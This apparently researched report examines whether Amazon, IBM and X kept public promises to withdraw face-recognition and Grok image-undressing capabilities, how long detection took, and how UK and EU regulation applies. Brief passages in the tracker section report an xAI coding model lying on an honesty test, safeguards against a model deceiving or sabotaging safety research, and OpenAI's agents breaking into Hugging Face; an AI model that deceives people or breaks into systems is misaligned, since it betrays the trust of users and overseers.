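| Setting | Does it continue? | Does the promise cover it? | Did the company know, and say so? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: US city police | No published proof | Yes, for criminal cases | Says the pause still holds | Narrow promise |
| Amazon: the FBI | Unknown | Yes in the post, probably not in the contract | Won't answer | Unresolved |
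| IBM: the Home Office platform | Contract includes police face matching, with no public record of a search yet | Only on the wider reading | Knew; the buyer published the contract and IBM defended it | Narrow promise |
| Grok: public account on X | Yes, much less often than before the limits | Yes | Tried to stop it | Poor enforcement |
| Grok: private chatbot, January 2026 | Yes, in most tries | Mostly on the wider reading | Had notice and gave no answer | Probably relocation |
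| Grok: private chatbot, late 2026 | Nobody has measured the rate | Probably | Unknown | Unresolved |

### Amazon

Amazon can point out that it has given customers, shareholders and journalists the same definition of the pause since late June 2020. In its 2022 proxy statement, it told shareholders that it would suspend or terminate access for any customer that broke its terms. Nobody has published proof that a police department used face comparison in a criminal case after the pause began. On this view, critics have confused a product with one of its functions.

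The critics' best evidence predates the FBI entry and concerns what Amazon knew. *Amazon won't say if its facial recognition moratorium applies to the feds* (2020) reported that Amazon spokesperson Kristin Brown declined to say whether the pause covered federal law enforcement. Amazon had already pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. A year earlier, its cloud chief, Andy Jassy, had said the company would provide the software to "any" government department.

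Six days after the announcement, Gomez wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, that the 102-word post "raises more questions than answers". Gomez asked whether the pause covered federal agencies such as ICE, whether it applied to existing contracts, and whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police during the pause. The contract clause appeared about ten days later and did not mention federal agencies or existing contracts. The lawyers who drafted it may never have seen the letter, but Amazon has since had more than six years to answer.

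Critics can also argue that Amazon has stayed in the police surveillance business. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes internal police emails in which an AWS sales team promoted other companies' products to police, including video search and face tracking from Veritone. But the pause in Amazon's post covered "Amazon's facial recognition technology", so selling Veritone's software would break the promise only if that software used Rekognition's face comparison. It would be worth asking both companies which software does the matching.

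For the FBI, the procedure stops at the first question. S.T.O.P. accuses Amazon of violating its own policy, but it assumes that the bureau was matching faces. FedScoop asked Amazon and the Justice Department whether that was so, and neither would clarify. If it were proved that the bureau was matching faces and that Amazon knew, the verdict would be relocation, because Amazon has declined since the first week to say whether the pause covers federal agencies.

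The former employee's claims about British police also remain unresolved.

### IBM

IBM's letter supports the company more than the headlines did. IBM (2020) limited the exit to "general purpose IBM" software and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic law enforcement should employ face recognition, which suggests that the company had not ruled out all police work. The letter also asked that AI used in law enforcement be tested for bias, with the tests audited and reported. Because the face algorithm for the new police service belongs to Idemia, IBM can say that it still offers no face recognition of its own.

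IBM had taken a similar position in *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*, arguing for targeted rules, such as a general requirement to get people's consent, so that society could keep the technology's benefits.

The critics' strongest argument begins with IBM's own publicity. On the day of the letter, Christopher Padilla tweeted that IBM's chief executive had "announced a sunset of facial recognition products", with no mention of "general purpose". ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reproduces the tweet. Padilla was IBM's vice-president for government and regulatory affairs, according to Shepardson's *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). The wider reading therefore came from one of the IBM executives best placed to know the scope of the promise, not from the public.

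About two months after the letter, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would also supply an interface and platform for Britain's National Law Enforcement Data Service. Police could use it to search for matches with the existing Police National Database's biometric algorithm. As in the 2023 contract, IBM would supply the system around somebody else's algorithm. This earlier deal makes it seem less likely that IBM changed its mind before the 2023 contract, and more likely that it never meant to leave this business.

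IBM does more than rent out computers under the 2023 contract. The Home Office notice describes a platform that holds the rules for processing each biometric search and connects the matching software to the systems officers use. Police could not use that software to search for a face without the platform.

The verdict is still that IBM made a narrow promise, mainly because of the third question. When reporters asked, IBM confirmed the work and argued that the promise allowed it. The argument may be poor, but IBM made it in public and so wasn't concealing the work. The 2020 tweet weakens IBM's position but doesn't change the verdict, because the letter was the formal statement and the limit was in its text.

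Two developments would change the verdict. One is police gaining access to passport photographs through the platform. The other is IBM's platform running a national service for searches that officers start on a phone after stopping somebody. Police could then use the system to identify people on the street, one at a time, without arresting them. The Home Office says the test results will inform its decision on whether to build such a service.

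### Grok

X's defence is strongest for the public account, where the number of images fell and most of the users who could still get them in the spring had found ways around the limits. X had imposed a real restriction there but enforced it poorly.

The company can argue that it never promised as much for the private chatbot, since the editing limit DW quoted named only "the Grok account". It can also argue that a firm introducing safeguards in stages will reach some settings later than others. The lower success rate in the second Reuters round is at least consistent with that.

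Critics can counter this by pointing to what happened after Reuters contacted the company. The Irish Examiner reports that the reporters began their second round five days after first asking for comment, and Grok still met 29 of 43 requests. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a model would still be this permissive after five days if its company were trying to close the gap, and a 95 per cent chance if it weren't (both figures are invented). The result would then be about 2.4 times as likely if the company wasn't trying, which would raise an even chance that it wasn't trying to 70 per cent. Five days is a short time to retrain a model, but long enough to announce that a fix is coming.

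xAI did not post one. Its stock reply to Reuters neither admitted that the capability continued nor described any attempt to stop it, although rival chatbots had shown that refusal was possible. Few readers would have taken X's talk of zero tolerance to stop at the public account. Relocation is therefore the likelier verdict for January. "Probably" is as far as the evidence goes, because nobody outside has seen what the engineers were working on that month.

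The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon could settle this. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the suits name SpaceX, X and the company formerly called xAI. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build Grok's appeal on sexual content and that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, so that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Emails or minutes proving this would rule out poor enforcement as the explanation, at least for the period they covered.

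For now, these are one side's allegations. Both states say the companies misled consumers about safeguards, and Oregon also argues that it was unlawful to offer Grok with such poor safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A court could accept Oregon's second argument without deciding whether anybody hid anything, so a checker should find out which claim a state has won before treating the judgment as proof of relocation.

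### Whether any withdrawal has passed

No outsider seems to have published a check confirming that an AI company's withdrawal held in every setting it covered. The closest evidence concerns Grok's public account, where AI Forensics and NBC News separately found a large reduction. This confirms part of a withdrawal in one setting, but the same reporters found the capability still available in the private settings.

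Some unconfirmed withdrawals may well be complete. Microsoft's retirement of emotion inference from its Face API would be among the easiest to check, because a tester could send the same photos through an old account and a new one now that both cut-off dates have passed. Meta's deletion of its face templates would be far harder to check, because only someone with access to Meta's storage and backups could look for them.

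The lack of a confirmed case of restraint is weak evidence about how companies behave, because people seldom publish a check that finds nothing wrong. Suppose companies make 100 withdrawals and honour 80 of them. Reporters check them all and write about 15 of the 20 failures, but only about one of the 80 successes. Anyone who reads the coverage will see 15 failures in 16 cases and may conclude that nearly every withdrawal is a sham, when only one in five was. A checker who starts the next case with that impression will think relocation far too likely, and weak evidence such as an inventory entry will seem to prove it.

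## What monitoring has caught, and how long it took

The detection lag is the time between a withdrawal and the first public evidence that the capability continued. The longer the lag, the more a company can gain by hiding a setting. Orrin, the invented face-matching company, made 16 million dollars a year by keeping quiet about the settings it had left open. At that rate, it would make about 57 million dollars during a 43-month lag and about 44,000 dollars during a one-day lag.

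Five findings have survived the organisation's reply. They don't all prove a broken promise, and whether the FBI matched any faces is still unresolved.

| Withdrawal | First public evidence, and lag | Who found it, and how | The organisation's reply | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon pauses police use of Rekognition, 10 June 2020 | FBI project, reported 25 January 2024: 43 months | FedScoop, in the Justice Department's AI inventory | The pause covers only police departments' face comparison in criminal investigations | The pause stayed as it was, and another federal agency began considering Rekognition |
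| IBM drops "general purpose" face recognition, 8 June 2020 | Award notice, 21 July 2023: 37 months, plus 41 days to the first press report | The Home Office published the notice; Wilding compared it with IBM's letter | The work is not mass surveillance and fits the 2020 commitment | IBM kept the contract |
| New Orleans limits police face recognition, 2022 | 2025: more than two years | The Washington Post, by asking for police records | The police superintendent credited a captain with drawing attention to the problem | Police paused the alerts; the council considered authorising them |
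| X limits the Grok account's image generation to subscribers, 8 or 9 January 2026 | The same day | NBC News and The Verge, by testing other settings | X declined to comment on closing the gaps | X announced wider limits on 14 January |
| X bars the Grok account from undressing real people, 14 January 2026 | 16 January: two days | The Guardian, in the standalone app | xAI answered Reuters' later questions with "Legacy Media Lies" | Nobody has measured the app's success rate since January |

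Two of the dates come from notices of the original stories. EPIC's *FedScoop* (2024) is dated 25 January, and Wilding's *IBM returns to facial recognition market while advocates claim incompatibility* (2023) dates the IBM story to 31 August.

The table leaves out Meta's return to face recognition, Axon's test in Edmonton and Google's dropped pledges on weapons, because the organisations made those changes openly. Charles Forrest's claims about Amazon remain unverified, and Meta's NameTag never reached a user. The story about Unit 8200's phone recordings came out before Microsoft's withdrawal and prompted it. San Francisco's five requests to neighbouring agencies are a valid case, but calculating a lag would require the date of each request.

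### Why some findings took years

Testing Grok took a phone, a free account and a photograph of someone who had agreed to it. When X announced its first limit, the app and the website were already running and reporters were already watching them, so they only had to try the same request there. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites the Guardian's finding that, after the second limit, people could still make the images in the standalone app and post them publicly on X. The images could therefore still reach the same audience, even though the Grok account no longer made them.

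IBM and the Home Office signed the contract only on 28 June 2023, so more than 36 of IBM's 37 months passed before there was a contract to conceal. The department published the award 23 days later, and reporters took another 41 days to notice it and write the story. Anyone with an alert set up for the Home Office's biometric contracts could have avoided most of that 41-day delay.

The lag also depends on which evidence counts as first. About two months after IBM's letter, the trade site Biometric Update reported a smaller IBM deal involving police face searches in Britain. If that report counts, IBM's lag was about two months, and the later contract only drew more attention to a known fact.

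The use in New Orleans began in early 2023 and continued for about two years before the public learned of it, the longest datable period of hidden use in the table. There was no city contract to find, so the alerts became public only through a newspaper's requests for police records.

Nobody outside knows when the FBI began Project Tyr. The department's September 2023 inventory didn't include it, so the entry was at most about five months old when FedScoop reported it. The project could have been much older, because the inventory was then a very poor guide to what the department's agencies did.

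*Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation to the US government from its National AI Advisory Committee, shows how incomplete the Justice Department's AI inventory was. The FBI had used face recognition in criminal investigations for almost a decade, but the inventory did not mention it. The inventory also left out face recognition at the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the federal firearms bureau, although government auditors had already reported significant use at all three. A 2023 update added a few entries but none of these. Anyone who took the omission as evidence that the FBI did not use face recognition would have been wrong for years.

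The inventory has since grown from four reported entries to 315 two years later, in 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. A new project like Tyr would probably come to light sooner now. The department still withholds some details as sensitive to law enforcement, but the Department of Justice (2025) says it has preferred to release partial entries where it could rather than withhold them entirely.

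One of the 2025 entries relates directly to Amazon's pause. The Marshals Service, which holds federal prisoners, is considering Rekognition for its prisoner records. The software would index the faces already on file and search for each new arrival's face among them, to avoid duplicate records. Unlike the FBI's entry, this one clearly describes face search by a law-enforcement agency.

The Marshals Service project could still fit Amazon's contract, because the Service may not be a "police department" and checking for duplicate records is not obviously a criminal investigation. But a reader of Amazon's 2020 post would hardly have expected it. The project was still in development or acquisition, so it doesn't yet show that the capability continued. AWS did not comment when FedScoop asked whether the pause covered the project.

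Reporters brought all five findings to public attention. Several organisations regularly track AI companies' promises, but none of them reported any of the five first, mainly because of the kind of evidence they use.

### A score built on what companies publish

In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies by splitting the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

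Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

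The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
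| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full scores for marking them. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9 per cent.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer. The paper gives two averages for how well companies secure them. Its summary reports 17 per cent, with 11 companies on zero, while its detailed scores give 22.9 per cent, with ten on zero. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed scores. The overall average of 53.3 per cent can be reproduced only with Palantir's full marks, so 22.9 per cent is probably correct. With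 either figure, securing weights has the lowest average of the eight areas scored.

A company that scores zero may still have excellent security for its weights and withhold the details so that thieves can't use them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could say more without any risk, since for each of these indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

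The method also can't distinguish a company that stopped something from one that only stopped it in public. Suppose an indicator measured whether Orrin had ended face matching. Orrin would earn the point by publishing an announcement. It would earn the same point if the casinos still had the software, because no Orrin document would mention that. The score is equally likely under restraint and relocation, so it isn't evidence for either.

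Contradictory evidence did not lower a company's score, even when it was published. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They scored this way because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule. The approach makes sense for measuring whether companies took any steps at all, but it would miss relocation, where a company takes a step in one setting and does the opposite in another.

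All eight commitments are to do something, such as test a model or report a flaw, and none is to stop offering a capability. They also concern generative AI. Amazon's score of 66.7 per cent and IBM's of 53.3 per cent are therefore not evidence about either company's promise on face recognition.

The method is useful for catching companies that claim more than their own documents support. Salesforce, a business-software company, counted its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws towards the commitments, but it got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. The evidence for this was public from the start.

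### Trackers of newer promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses broader evidence. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used news reports, research and the companies' survey answers as well as official documents, all gathered by 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with an F and, for the first time, did not return the survey.

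The Future of Life Institute's index includes the case closest to a relocation by a company, in which Grok's app kept making images of undressed people after X's announcement. The index cites the Guardian for this, reports no test of its own, and came out about six months after the Guardian's story. Its reviewers criticised xAI for the images, some of which showed minors, but did not separate the harm on X from what continued in the app. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful".

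In the survey, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It indicated that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A direct question can therefore reveal hidden internal use if the company is willing to answer. But OpenAI disclosed this use itself, and it had not promised to avoid using the model internally.

Most press attention went to another of the index's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came near certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The change may matter more than anything in the table of detections, but no capability moved, and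 readers can see what changed by comparing the old and new texts.

Missed deadlines are even easier to see. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, checked them in February 2025, when the policies were due. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) carries the group's announcement that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* simply lists which companies have published a policy and which haven't. Twelve have, but Mistral still had not in mid-2026.

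Neither tracker has caught a relocation, and neither could, because both check only whether a document exists. Anyone who looks on the day a document is due can see if it is missing, but once it exists, the company passes, whatever it does afterwards.

The Midas Project's other tracker, Watchtower, comes closer because it compares companies' conduct with their policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes its main findings. In one case, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. xAI either broke its rule or read it very narrowly, but it did so openly.

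In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a misreading but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI held that the protections were needed only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. Because that condition was undefined, OpenAI could decide afterwards what it had promised, as IBM could with "general purpose".

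Google's Deep Think is the closest case Watchtower has found to a hidden setting. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any material increase in performance. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had also done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document.

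Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced model for those seven days. The jump in the score makes that plausible, but a company can also raise a score by letting the same model reason for longer, and Google has not confirmed the inference. Even if it is right, this would be a new model without a published evaluation, not a relocation, because Google had not withdrawn anything. The method is still worth copying, because outsiders can measure a sudden change in what a product can do even when the company doesn't announce what it changed.

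Models that stay inside a company leave no such trace. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked Tyler Johnson, founder of The Midas Project, whether the models OpenAI used internally had reached the highest danger level in the company's policy, which calls for safeguards before development can continue. "I think a plain reading of it would say yes," Johnson answered. His group already had the policy, but it couldn't compare the models' behaviour with it until the incident made that behaviour public.

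None of the findings that Gallagher describes is a relocation, so the count for all these bodies is zero. That is weak evidence of how often companies relocate capabilities. The trackers can still help a checker, who needs a dated copy of a promise to show that a company broke it.

### The cases nobody has found

Only two of the five findings look like relocations. Grok's private chatbot probably was one, and the New Orleans alerts fit the description with some reservations. A relocation that works leaves no public evidence, so the most successful ones are missing from this count. The count therefore can't be used to estimate what share of suspicious cases, or of all withdrawals by AI companies, are relocations.

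The cases that come to light are also unrepresentative. Suppose there have been 100 relocations, and outsiders find 90 per cent of the 20 in consumer products, 30 per cent of the 30 in sales to public bodies, and 2 per cent of the 50 in sales to private businesses or use inside the company.

| Where the capability continued | Relocations | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 20 | 18 |
| Sales to public bodies | 30 | 9 |
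| Private businesses and internal use | 50 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 28 |

These numbers are all invented, but they show how misleading the detected cases can be. Consumer products make up a fifth of the relocations but almost two thirds of those found. Someone who read only the 28 stories would think relocation was a problem with chatbots and phone apps, even though half of it took place where almost nobody could look.

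The real table has the same bias. Two of its five rows come from one chatbot in one week, and the other three involve public bodies, whose records outsiders can read or request. No row covers a sale to a private business, such as Orrin's casinos, or use inside a laboratory. If each such relocation had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, nearly 150 could happen and there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the public had heard of none.

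Scrutiny also depends on how well known the company is. Amazon, IBM and X drew reporters' attention because their announcements had made headlines. A small supplier of face-matching software can make the same promise on its website, and reporters may never check it against the supplier's contracts. The scorecards don't fill this gap because they focus on large developers of general AI models.

The recorded lags are also biased toward short ones, because a recent withdrawal can only have a short lag. Suppose a group of companies all relocated a capability two years ago, in settings so obscure that discovery takes five years on average, with the same chance every month. By now, outsiders would have found about a third of the cases, after an average of 11 months. A reader who saw only those cases would conclude that relocations come out within a year, even though the other two thirds were still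 running undetected.

The short lags recorded for withdrawals made in 2025 and 2026 are therefore mostly evidence about products that are easy to test. Amazon and IBM made their promises in 2020, so the slower kinds of evidence had time to appear.

To estimate how often companies relocate a capability they have withdrawn, researchers would have to list withdrawals as they are announced, pick some at random, including those that drew no complaints, and check every setting where each capability might still be used. They would have to publish the cases where they found nothing and count separately the settings they could not inspect. Many of those would be sales to private businesses and internal use, so even a careful study would probably produce only a wide range.

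## Writing promises and laws that can be checked

A law on AI products can regulate the setting where a capability is offered or the capability itself. If a rule covers only social networks, a company can comply by moving the capability to an app of its own. A rule against any system that undresses real people applies wherever the company offers that system. When the Grok images spread in January 2026, European regulators mostly had rules for particular settings. Since December, the European Union has also had a rule against the capability itself.

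### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not Grok's own app

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 3 February, in Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the regulator announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The reason lies in how the Act sorts services:

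1. The Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography.
2. Other users could see the images that the Grok account posted on X. X therefore had a duty to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images there, and to take them down quickly.
3. Someone who made the same image in the Grok app dealt only with the chatbot. If the chatbot didn't search the web and no other user saw the result, the duties on illegal content didn't apply.
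4. If the image was pornographic, a separate part of the Act applied, but that part requires only age checks.

Suppose a man used the app to make a nude picture of a colleague and kept it to himself. The company's only duty under the Act was to check that he was an adult. If he made the picture after 6 February, when it became illegal in Britain to create such an image or ask for one, he committed an offence but the company did not.

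There is a partial way round this, because the Act does cover images that people can share with other users of a chatbot. WIRED found public links to sexualised images on Grok.com in June, so the duties might extend to those pages. The duties still wouldn't apply to images that users keep private.

Ofcom's own testing had the same scope. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, records that Ofcom planned a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using its own accounts and devices. An audit like that can show whether X's limits worked on X, but it can't detect relocation to the app.

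On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the part of its case about X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them, to concentrate on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes open pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it.

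The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and the remaining part of the case covers intimate images made without consent. So Ofcom appears to have narrowed the case to finish sooner, as it says it did. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, but had not added one to its case page by 2 December.

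### Is Grok part of X?

The EU's Digital Services Act also applies to a particular setting. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. AI Forensics argued in January that the Act covers X but not Grok's website and mobile apps. It said this allows "regulatory arbitrage", because the harmful capability stays available on the website and apps as pressure on X grows.

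Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reads the law more broadly. Article 34 of the Act covers risks from a platform's service "and its related systems". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed the risks from Grok. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

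Vergnolle's argument is strong for the Grok account and the tab inside X. It also has some force for pictures that people make in the app and then post on X, since the app adds to the risk on the platform. It is much weaker for a picture that never leaves the app. Even where the argument succeeds, X's duty is only to assess and reduce a risk, not to stop making the images.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, may have to choose between these readings. It opened a case on 26 January, and its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the subject as the deployment of Grok's functions "into X". That wording covers the standalone products only marginally, if at all. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk report before adding those functions. PPC Land's *Europe confronts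 X over Grok risks* lists Articles 34, 35 and 42 as the provisions X may have infringed.

On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. That day the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, about 31 months after opening the case in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings in August 2028, and its reply and a final decision would come later. The Grok case may well move faster, because there is less to dispute about child abuse images than about advertisements. A final decision against X could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

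A nearer deadline is the end of 2026. AI Forensics notes that in January the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until then. Those documents are the best evidence of whether the company chose to leave the app permissive or was still trying to fix it. The Commission should extend the order if it hasn't already.

### A ban that follows the capability

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had supported a ban on sexualised deepfakes because existing law, such as the Digital Services Act, dealt mainly with how the images spread on platforms.

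The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids companies from putting such a system on the EU market or into service. It mentions no specific kind of product, so the same rule applies to an app, a website, a chatbot inside a social network and a programming interface.

A company breaks the rule if its system is meant for making these images. Few companies would admit to that, and a case against a general chatbot such as Grok would probably depend on the alternative test. That test requires both that the images be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and that the system lack reasonable and adequate safeguards.

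The introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Product tests are well suited to checking both conditions. Repeating a plain request in each setting shows whether the outcome is reproducible, and rival chatbots that refuse the same requests are evidence of the state of the art. However, the law sets no limit on how often such requests may succeed, so a company and a regulator could disagree about the same results.

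The amendment also lets one regulator examine Grok on X, in the app and on the website. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both, and for systems inside very large platforms. If an unrelated firm built its own image app on Grok's model, a national authority would normally handle that app. The ban would still cover the capability, but the AI Office might not be the one to find it.

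| Rule | Grok on X | Grok's own app and website | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK duties on illegal content | Covered | Not covered if nobody else sees the image and the chatbot doesn't search the web (Ofcom's position in February) | Assess and reduce the risk that users meet illegal material |
| UK rules on publishing pornography | X has separate duties to protect children | Covered if the chatbot can make pornography | Check users' ages |
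| EU Digital Services Act | Covered | Disputed | Assess and reduce risks |
| EU ban on intimate images | Covered | Covered | Have adequate safeguards, or stay off the EU market |

The ban applies to Grok.com as well as X, but it covers less than X promised to withdraw. It covers only realistic pictures that show exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, or explicit sexual activity. In January, X promised that the Grok account would stop putting real people in bikinis, but an app that puts them in bikinis today would usually be within the law. The ban would cover the full nudity that AI Forensics and The Verge obtained, but probably not many of the pictures in the Reuters test, since the reporters did not ask for nudity.

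The ban also applies only within the EU. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the AI Act for letting companies export systems they may not sell inside the EU. A company could comply with the ban by switching the function off for European users, then announce that it had ended "nudification" while still selling it everywhere else, which would be a clear case of relocation.

The ban also does not stop a company from developing the ability to make such images. That exemption is hard to avoid, because a model that can draw the human body for a medical textbook has most of what it needs to make a picture of somebody undressed.

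Penalties under the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so testers can ask for a standard number of test requests and a maximum acceptable success rate.

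A rule tied to a setting can still be better when the harm depends on an audience, because a duty on the platform addresses that harm directly and doesn't restrict private use.

### When a regulator makes a promise binding

X has already made one promise, unrelated to Grok, that a regulator checks on a timetable. In May 2026, Ofcom accepted X's commitments on handling British users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist material. X had delivered its first quarterly report by October, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Ofcom found that X was reviewing users' reports faster, but it was still concerned about how well X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

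Five months after the promise, outsiders therefore knew which half of it was going badly. The FBI's project with Amazon took 43 months to become public. The main difference is that X had agreed in advance to report, while Amazon's pause came with no reporting. X still writes the reports itself, so Ofcom would need its own tests to catch a false one.

The amended AI Act gives the AI Office a stronger version of this tool. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding and close the case. The office must publish the main content of its decision. It can reopen the case if the company breaks a commitment or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also fine the company for a breach and add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

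If xAI offered to block undressing in the Grok account, the AI Office could refuse to accept the commitment until it also named the app, the website and the programming interface. But these commitments exist to secure compliance with the AI Act, so they can't turn a wider voluntary promise, such as Amazon's pause, into law.

### When a misleading withdrawal is illegal

American law has no general rule about withdrawing AI capabilities, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. § 45) prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

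The reasonable consumer is much like the reasonable reader who judges whether a withdrawal counts as restraint. Under the same policy statement, accurate details further down a page may not make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline. So a company can't safely announce that it has "ended face matching" and mention the exceptions only in its service terms.

The commission applied this law to face recognition in its 2021 case against Everalbum, a Californian company whose Ever app stored people's photographs and could group them by face. The commission alleged that from July 2018 Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on. People in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU got that choice. For everyone else, face recognition was on by default until April 2019, and they couldn't turn it off.

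According to the complaint, Everalbum also used some customers' photographs to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses, and kept photographs it had promised to delete when customers closed their accounts. The company settled, and the commission ordered it to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the face data it had taken without consent, and the models and algorithms it had built with them.

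Everalbum had not announced a withdrawal, but its case closely resembles one. The company told everybody something that was true in only four places. The order corrected the statement and also made Everalbum give up the software it had gained from the deception.

The weakness is that the commission generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first breach of section 5, so it did not fine Everalbum. Once a company breaks an order, the commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. States also have their own consumer laws, which Virginia and Oregon are using against the companies behind Grok.

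Materiality is another obstacle. A person who uploads family photographs clearly cares whether the app scans faces, but it is harder to show that Amazon's pause on police use changed what an ordinary shopper bought. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 14a-9 separately protects shareholders by barring materially false or misleading statements in proxy material. Amazon's 2022 proxy statement used the narrow wording, as a careful lawyer would advise.

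A narrow promise that a company states clearly and keeps is not deceptive, however small it is.

### California, New York and models kept inside the company

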